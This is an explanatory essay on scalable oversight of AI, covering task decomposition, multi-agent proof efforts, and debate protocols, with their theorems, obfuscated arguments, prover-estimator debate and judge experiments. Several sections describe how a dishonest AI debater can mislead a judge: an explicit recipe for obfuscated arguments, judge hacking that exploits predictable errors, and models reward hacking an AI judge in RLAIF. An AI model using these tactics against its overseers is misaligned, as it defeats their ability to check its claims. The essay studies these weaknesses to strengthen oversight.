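*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied decomposition to a more realistic task. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, and continued until one was left. People could judge each summary against a short text without reading the book. The model produced sensible summaries of whole books, though few were as good as the ones people write. A book is easy to divide because its text comes in order. But a remark in chapter two may matter only because of something in chapter thirty, and whoever summarises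 chapter two can't know that.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the third claim, about errors, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. At the time, leading models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks. The team used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move, and gave it the position, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle. With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly.

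The experiment might have failed if the system hadn't discarded long or badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than independent errors would explain. One move took 18 rounds to settle. The experiment shows that voting can control errors over a million steps when the errors are mostly independent, but the team supplied the steps, so it doesn't test whether a model can find them.

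In August 2026, dozens of agents running a model from the AI company Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They took 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had had a 99.9% chance of being right and nothing had caught the errors, the chance of a correct proof would have been less than one in a trillion. The proof assistant Lean caught the errors. Lean cannot detect that an unproved statement is false, so other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, these checks exposed several false statements early.

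The agents also needed to keep track of how the parts fit together. In early attempts they lost track of which theorem depended on which, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that maintains a graph of these dependencies. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. The original run followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, so the agents had a rough outline of a working proof from the start.

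The Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence that AI can find a decomposition, because it had no known proof to follow. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that this cannot happen and others to prove that it can. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and passed useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean.

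People therefore did some of the coordinating and had also supplied an important idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the solution relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows out of infinitely many well-behaved layers. The agents still found steps that experts had not found.

Even so, these successes are weak evidence for the strong assumption, because mathematics suits it unusually well. By definition, anyone can check every step of a formal proof using fixed rules, so producing more proofs cannot show that other kinds of knowledge have arguments that can be checked this way. Lean also stops errors from building up, even when all the agents share the same mistaken belief. In the Towers of Hanoi, voting works partly because correct answers are identical and easy to count.

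The transit question has none of these advantages. No program can reject a bad forecast of passenger numbers, and two good assessments of a route may share hardly a sentence. Meyerson and colleagues expect similar difficulties when they extend their method from carrying out a plan to devising one. They also leave open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or none that anyone could feasibly discover. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, which amplification allows. It also notes that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results. If X tends to underestimate construction costs, every copy of X does too, so a total built from hundreds of their estimates will be too low even though the copies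 agree.

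## Truth is easier to defend than falsehood

Splitting a question into parts gives an overseer steps she can judge, but usually far too many to check. In debate, two AIs compete over which step she should look at. This helps her only if the competition favours the debater who is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

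### The debate game

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. A win for one is a loss for the other. They choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so the rules never force anyone to lie.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped listening earlier, she might have chosen the wrong place. She doesn't have to think of these points herself, because each debater gains by pointing out what the other left out.

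A debater who abandons the line of argument, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed Hawaii, loses, so the debaters don't move on to comparing beaches or summer temperatures. A debater also loses if a single flaw is exposed, however good their other points were.

If Bob can refute every lie, debate has *soundness*, meaning that a false claim cannot win. Debate also needs *completeness*, meaning that a true claim can win, and the claim about lies does not guarantee this. A judge who found every objection convincing would reject true claims as well as false ones.

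### How a short debate can settle a huge question

To see how much the game could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. With a single statement x from one adviser, H can settle the problems in NP. With more turns, Alice has a winning strategy on question q if

∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) = 1

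In words, she can make a statement x such that, whatever Bob replies (y), she can make a further statement z, and so on until H accepts. With polynomially many turns, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfectly played debate gives the right answer.

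One example is counting primes. There are six below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, she must give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to seven. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice must then split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
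|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5. She can choose where to put the extra prime, but she can't get rid of it because her counts have to add up. If she had said six, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no winning challenge. For the more than 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take a hundred halvings, and the judge would still test only one number.

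*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit of a million simple logic gates computes the answer, and Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she lies about the final output, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of that gate. The judge reads only the gate's number, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more bits for the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

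Their main theorem is that for any problem debate can solve efficiently, the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits to decide a question n bits long. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question, because a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ places she might look, and those places must include all n bits.

Irving and colleagues treat the link to complexity theory as an analogy. The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a person is one.

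### What the proof takes for granted

The prime debate depends on four premises. First, Bob has to play well. He would have lost if he had challenged the numbers below 8, where Alice's count was right. Second, the judge has to be right about the last step. A judge who thinks 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) would let a similar lie through. Third, nobody can forge the deciding evidence. Anyone can check whether 15 is prime, but debate can't settle a disagreement about a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Fourth, Alice can't change her earlier answers. If she could revise her count for 8–11 once Bob had moved on to 14–15, she could always claim the extra prime was in a range he was no longer examining.

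Designers have some control over two of these conditions. They can hold Alice to what she has already said, and they can train Bob to play better, although no real debater has the unlimited computing power that the theorem assumes. They cannot make disputes end in steps that a limited judge gets right, or make the deciding evidence open to inspection, so these two conditions are debate's assumptions about the structure of the world.

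In 2018 Irving and colleagues measured how much it matters that a liar must commit to one false answer. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. The players took turns showing the judge single pixels, which they could not fake. One player argued for the true digit, and the other tried to make the judge prefer a false one. In one of the two conditions, the second player had to name the false digit in advance.

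| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar commits in advance | Honest wins, liar free to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

With six pixels, requiring the liar to commit to one false digit at the start cut its wins from 25.6% to 11.1%. The researchers tried all nine false digits and counted a win for the committed liar if any of them worked, so it lost only the ability to change its lie mid-game. Both players searched through thousands of continuations before each move, so the result fairly represents strong play against a fixed judge. The result doesn't show whether arguments in words behave the same way.

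Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The claim that a 5 was an 8, for example, was probably hard to refute because the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink. An honest player could not disprove it by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke.

### Short lies and long rebuttals

In Tyre's minimum-wage example, the case takes a few sentences and the reply is as long as a slim textbook. He argues that the length itself helps the liar, because a longer reply gives the liar more to attack. If the reply makes 50 claims, and each has a 1% chance of containing something a liar can make look wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

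The rules of debate remove much of this advantage. Instead of writing the textbook, Bob can deny one claim on which the short argument depends, such as that employers will hire just as many people at a higher wage, and Alice then has to defend it. If he needs a long argument, he can state the conclusion of its first half and let Alice choose which half to dispute. Repeating this narrows an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step in ten rounds. The length of Bob's argument doesn't help Alice if every step is sound and the judge can see that it is, because she loses if she attacks a step he can defend. The 1% in the example is therefore the judge's chance of mistaking a sound claim for a faulty one.

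However, some cases rest on many separate facts rather than a chain of steps, and the judge may not have time to hear them all. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this problem by treating the world as a list of features. The debaters take turns revealing features truthfully, and the judge updates her beliefs perfectly. If each debater has N turns, debate reaches the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N features, but the result can be as wrong as possible when the answer depends on N + 1.

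Suppose a bridge is safe only if ten parts are all sound. As far as the judge knows, each part has an even chance of being sound, and in fact they all are. An honest debater with five turns shows that five parts are sound, while the liar talks about something irrelevant, such as the paint. The judge, reasoning correctly, gives the bridge a 1 in 32 chance of being safe. In other cases the liar can stall by revealing a problem that was unlikely to exist, so that the honest debater has to use one or more turns to show that an equally unlikely fix is in place. This version of Tyre's objection holds even if the judge reasons perfectly, as long as her time is short.

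This depends, though, on debaters who only reveal facts and never have to make a claim specific enough to check. A liar who had to name the faulty part of the bridge would lose at once, just as Alice loses when she has to say where the seventh prime is. Irving and colleagues would also reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows the question can't be settled within the limit.

Kovařík and Carey find that debate does better when the evidence consists of independent pros and cons, as it roughly does when someone chooses a car. Each fact then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the answer (the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false). Each debater presents the strongest facts on one side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The remaining error is the difference in weight between the facts that each side had no time to present.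 They also derive a warning sign for their model that is easy to check. If reversing the order of speaking changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### Judges with predictable mistakes

People judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues list this among the ways debate could fail. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which stylistic devices such as jargon and padding also moved verdicts, by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. The experiment included only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

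A judge's error rate matters less than whether a debater can predict where she will err. Suppose a dispute could end at any of 1,000 steps, and the judge would be wrong about ten of them. She would be wrong 1% of the time if the last step were random, but the debaters choose it. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the steps the judge would get wrong. He develops the argument with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026).

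Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help only if the jurors make different mistakes, as with the repeated votes in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, but a liar will look for steps that most people get wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI jurors who discussed each debate after reading it. In panels of seven built from one model, outnumbered jurors gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. The researchers had used instructions to give jurors the wrong beliefs, so some jurors may have kept those beliefs because they were following the instructions.

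Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests changing the rules instead. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and Bob, who is trying to refute it, may tamper with some of the judge's answers. Alice therefore needs a case that doesn't depend on any small number of those answers. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how to choose ε. If designers set it too low, a liar can still exploit some of the judge's blind spots, and if they set it too high, Bob can defeat true claims as well.

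### Older versions of the claim

John Milton asked in *Areopagitica* (1644) who ever knew truth "put to the worse, in a free and open encounter". John Stuart Mill was less hopeful in *On Liberty* (1859). He called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, and wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion was that people would keep rediscovering it until it appeared at a favourable moment.

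Mill's examples don't count directly against debate, because debaters get equal turns and don't face persecution. His explanation of why truth survives is harder to dismiss, because it depends on people rediscovering the truth over ages, and a judge has to decide after a few rounds.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts give conditions under which Milton would be right. They consider parties who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A sufficiently sceptical buyer can learn the truth from a single seller. If the seller of a car doesn't produce an inspection report, the buyer assumes the worst, so every seller whose report is better than the worst has a reason to produce it. A buyer who fails to draw that inference can still learn the truth from two parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed, because each wants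 to reveal what the other wants to hide. Competition alone is not generally enough, since two sellers may both profit from withholding the same information.

Debate meets the condition about interests by design, because one debater's win is the other's loss. The hidden coin example violates the premise that evidence is verifiable. Milgrom and Roberts also put no limit on how much information the buyer can take in. With such a limit, the honest debater in the bridge example runs out of turns.

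### When persuasion wins

If a debater can lie to a particular judge more easily than an opponent can refute the lie, debate rewards whatever persuades the judge, true or not. Even then, having an opponent may be better than having none. Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on an AI judge's scores, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the model learned to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding a debate opponent reduced the problem.

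That protection may not last as debaters improve, even if the judge gets no worse at judging. Suppose the judge is wrong about one in every 1,000 steps where a dispute could end. A debater who can examine 100 of those steps has about a 10% chance of finding a mistake to exploit, while one who can examine 10,000 is almost certain to find one. The honest debater can search just as hard, but if both sides can find mistakes that favour them, the verdict depends on who exploits those mistakes better.

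## A flaw in a long argument can be found

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knows which half of the range to challenge because he knows which half contains Alice's false count. The theorem behind that example assumes he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and they can be certain that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after encountering it in debates between people.

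### Two debaters who say the same thing

In the illustration, the debaters disagree about whether the challenge number RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. Bob, who is honest, says it does. He reports the result of the standard primality test, states a lemma, and argues that the test is always right if the lemma is true. Alice says it has none. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to deny that there is one in that range. She picks a number X in the range so that a factor seems equally likely on either side, then claims that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root.

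Bob knows that one of Alice's two claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he would find the factor after about a thousand rounds. Alice can likewise reply that one of the steps in his argument must be wrong, though she can't say which. Whichever argument the judge explores, she ends up at a single step that one debater says is correct and the other admits is probably right. Every step she checks in Bob's argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in Alice's, and the judge would have to land on the factor to find the false one.

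The example works only while nobody can factor the number, and in early December 2026 there was no sign that anyone had. Germany's cybersecurity agency opened a review because of a rumour that an AI lab had broken encryption of this size (The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). Geller reports that experts saw no evidence of such a break (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). The public factoring record is RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits instead of 2,048. An Anthropic researcher factored it in September with help from the company's model Claude (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

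Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so the lack of a known mistake counts in his favour. Debate has a problem when the honest argument is also long and the honest debater has no such explanation.

### How to build an argument that nobody can fault

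Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater, Alice, can defend a wrong answer. She looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim has to support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. She asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies her answer, and then defends both assertions the same way.

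The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Let F be a false statement, and let A, B and C be unrelated statements that each have an even chance of being true, as far as either debater knows. Alice supports F with two claims: A, and A ⇒ F (A implies F). Exactly one of them is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one, while a false statement implies anything. She then uses B to support the first claim and C to support the second, which leaves her with four claims:

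| If it happens that | the only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

The four cases are equally likely, so neither debater can do better than guess which claim is false. After twenty rounds Alice has about a million claims (2²⁰), only one of which is false.

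The physics debates showed that something similar works in ordinary language. The team had already changed the rules to stop simpler tricks. One new rule let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later part of the debate, which exposed debaters who changed the meaning of a word partway through. When the debaters were human, a teammate played the copy. These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. The team found that they could build one for every physics question they were studying, including puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They knew of no easier way to find the flaw than to check every step.

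Honest arguments on these questions were hard to tell apart from dishonest ones. An honest case had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which is a lot to ask of a layperson. However, the team built the examples themselves and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so nobody knows how often the tactic would succeed.

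One commenter proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. The reply was that an expert may well find the argument suspicious, but for reasons that are hard to defend to a judge. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't. Debate is bad at handling this kind of knowledge, which comes from examples.

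Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments first, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. This works if the arguments are short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024, has the same restriction. For a large piece of software, it would require documentation that answered every plausible criticism in advance.

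Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can vouch for an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is small, or if it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. A few random checks will probably miss a single fatal error in a long argument, just as they would probably miss a single conflict in a conference schedule. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

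### Making the other debater find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026) shifts the burden of finding an error from Bob to Alice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues first posted the protocol in 2025, and their July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem.

Alice, the *prover*, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that it is. Alice receives a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gives to her answer. Each round then has five steps:

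1. Alice says whether Bob's current probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims, and an agreed rule determines how their answers settle the claim.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a verdict of 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she scores the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she scores the reverse, and if she said "about right", she scores nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
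5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, which starts from the probability that Bob has just given it.

In the last round, the judge gives the verdict on the final subclaim. Alice has to state her evidence for that subclaim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor the evidence to the dispute. She gains when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent with each other or with the judge's verdict, but only if she predicts the direction of the inconsistency.

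In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice might divide the range into four parts, each equally likely to contain the factor, and claim of each part that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice then has to pick one claim and say whether 75% is too high or too low. If she says "too low" and the debate goes on to reveal the truth, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four. Her average gain is zero, and Bob doesn't need to find the factor to keep it there.

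### Stable arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose an honest Alice supports a claim with 100 subclaims that must all be true, and they are. Bob says that the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is wrong, but he can't tell which. He gives each a 99% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent, and Alice can show only that one of them is off by one percentage point. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice a win only if her argument is *stable*.

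Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and f the rule that combines them. Let z′ be a random list of answers in which each answer, taken by itself, has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The errors may be connected in any way. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, at every point the debate might reach, for every ε and every such z′,

P[f(z′) ≠ f(z)] ≤ ρε

If each subclaim has a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times as large. The theorem's proof did not work with the original definition, which used the probability of each answer given the others. The corrected definition uses each answer's overall probability. For the 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

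Errors are much easier to find under some other rules. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%, and ρ is 66/17, just under 4. But if Alice says that only 50 papers are sound and support the claim, a single error is enough to remove the majority. A random check might have only a 2% chance of finding that error, and ρ is 50.

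Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and V Alice's total score. The completeness guarantee is that if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, then on average she scores

E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

however Bob plays. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so when Bob's story finally conflicts with the judge or with his own later estimates, Alice wins back more than his earlier lies cost her. If each of the two conditions fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers all but 2γ of them.

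The soundness guarantee does not need stability. For any strategy Alice chooses, there is a Bob who keeps her average score over all questions to

E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where Bob can make the margin η as small as he likes by computing more. With a small enough margin, an Alice who is right half the time earns only about half of what an honest Alice can earn.

This guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks, for two reasons. First, the amount of computing Bob may use under the theorem grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For 99 papers this factor exceeds 10⁸⁹, so the protocol suits arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time. Second, the proof constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers, which nobody would have during training. It shows that a good and reasonably small Bob exists, but not that training would find him. Because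 the right strategy for Bob depends on what Alice does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to her.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that works for the same stable arguments and requires less of Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each, and her answers must imply the claim. If Bob can show that the argument is more sensitive to errors than an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one. The judge checks the last claim.

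Bob sometimes picks subclaims with unequal probabilities. A set of answers is *sensitive* if changing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a nonnegative weight tᵢ, making the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. This smallest total is the *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the theory of computation, and it equals the lowest ρ for which that step of the argument is ρ-stable. He then picks each subclaim with probability tᵢ divided by the total. If Alice's claim is false, her false answers form a sensitive set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example of the 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17.

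Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1/64, so about 190 runs are enough to catch the lie 95% of the time. By comparison, if every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. This guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one averages over many questions. Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together. He doesn't have to adapt to her or know which of her answers are false.

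The theorem assumes the judge answers correctly. If she wrongly rejects even 1% of true claims, an honest Alice will probably lose at least one of 190 runs, so designers would have to compare how often Alice loses with how often the judge errs.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a *black box*, meaning that the only way to learn its verdict on a question is to ask. Take a tree with d levels, different questions at the bottom, and a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at every split. Let m be the number of bottom-level questions that Bob and the judge put to human judgment between them. Whatever method they use, there is another set of verdicts that reverses the truth of the main claim but changes their chance of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ. The changed verdicts are so thinly spread that Bob and the judge will probably never ask about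 any of them, and if they don't, they see the same record in both cases. To give the right answer with probability 1 − δ in both, they need

m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ

If each of the three levels has 99 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 99, and being right 95% of the time takes at least 873,000 questions. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and sees the whole tree from the start. Under this model of human judgment, stability is therefore necessary for checking with few questions, and better rules cannot replace it.

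Some protocols in complexity theory avoid such limits by using the inner workings of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to work for human judgment, because someone would have to read its "code". They leave open whether another way of relaxing the black-box assumption would help, or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Whether true claims have stable arguments

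These theorems don't show how many true claims have stable arguments, and this is where debate depends on the structure of the world. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledged the gap when they presented the first version of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. She pointed out that anyone can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, whereas the original problem was to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Jacob Pfau replied that the result might still be news to the many people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness.

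The lower bound has since strengthened Barnes's position, because her examples depend on many steps that must all be right, and no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can check such arguments efficiently. But she also thinks the problem might be rare. Her recipe may fail for many claims because of how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Most of what debaters know may also have a compact, stable argument, and she suspects that the honest side in her physics debates could have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence. Translation from a language no overseer speaks looks like a counterexample, though perhaps an unusual one.

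Independent evidence is the main known source of stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving draw on the work of John von Neumann, who showed how to get reliable results from unreliable parts by taking majority votes. As with the repeated votes in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, this works only if the errors are mostly independent, so someone has to determine that the evidence is independent. If the 66 papers all rely on one faulty survey, a judge who checks any one of them may pass it because it reports the survey accurately. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given just three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

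In some fields it is hard to imagine what independent evidence would be. Pfau suggested testing this with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Irving noted that debaters could in theory manufacture evidence by turning a question into many related mathematical ones, but that Alice could not answer the new questions.

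Prover-estimator debate also requires Bob to know what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theory assumes two copies of the same model, or similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Designers can largely arrange this themselves, for example by training both debaters from one model and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't require Bob to know what Alice knows, because a random check works equally well whether or not Alice knows which of her answers are false.

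### True claims that depend on every step

Obfuscated arguments can win a debate that lacks these protections, but a debate that has them rejects many true claims if stable arguments are rare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Designers would notice the problem, because Alice's average score in training would stay below a known threshold, but they would still have no way to reward her for being right about the rejected claims.

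Long proofs are the clearest case. If a proof has 1,000 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half lowers ρ to 2 but takes ten levels, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so checking it takes about as much work as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

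That leaves informal claims that depend on every step, some of which matter a great deal to an overseer. For example, a program is free of backdoors only if every part of it is. Alice can use hundreds of separate tests to support the claim that the program works, and the protocol rewards that kind of evidence. But a program with a backdoor that responds only to a secret password would pass them all.

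## What debate experiments show about whether truth wins

Theorems can establish what an honest debater could achieve before a judge with given abilities, but only experiments can show whether real judges side with the truth. A convincing experiment would show that judges are more accurate after a debate than when they decide alone or simply trust the AI. The gain would have to come from the truth being easier to defend, not from debaters quoting a text the judge can't see. It would also have to grow, or at least persist, as debaters improve, because training makes them better at persuading as well as at finding mistakes.

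Most trials compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

### Debates about a hidden story

The early trials used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their review of earlier work that these debates did not make judges significantly more accurate.

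Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters had read but the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge certified quotations from the story (Michael, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, talk). Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

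In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues optimised language models for persuasiveness and had weaker models judge their debates. The judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Human judges also made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy. Judges' verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as debate's supporters had hoped.

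The hidden text makes these results hard to interpret. If the question is why a character left home, the honest debater may be able to quote the sentence that gives the reason, while the liar has nothing as good to quote. The judge can then find the answer by comparing quotations, without following an argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage herself.

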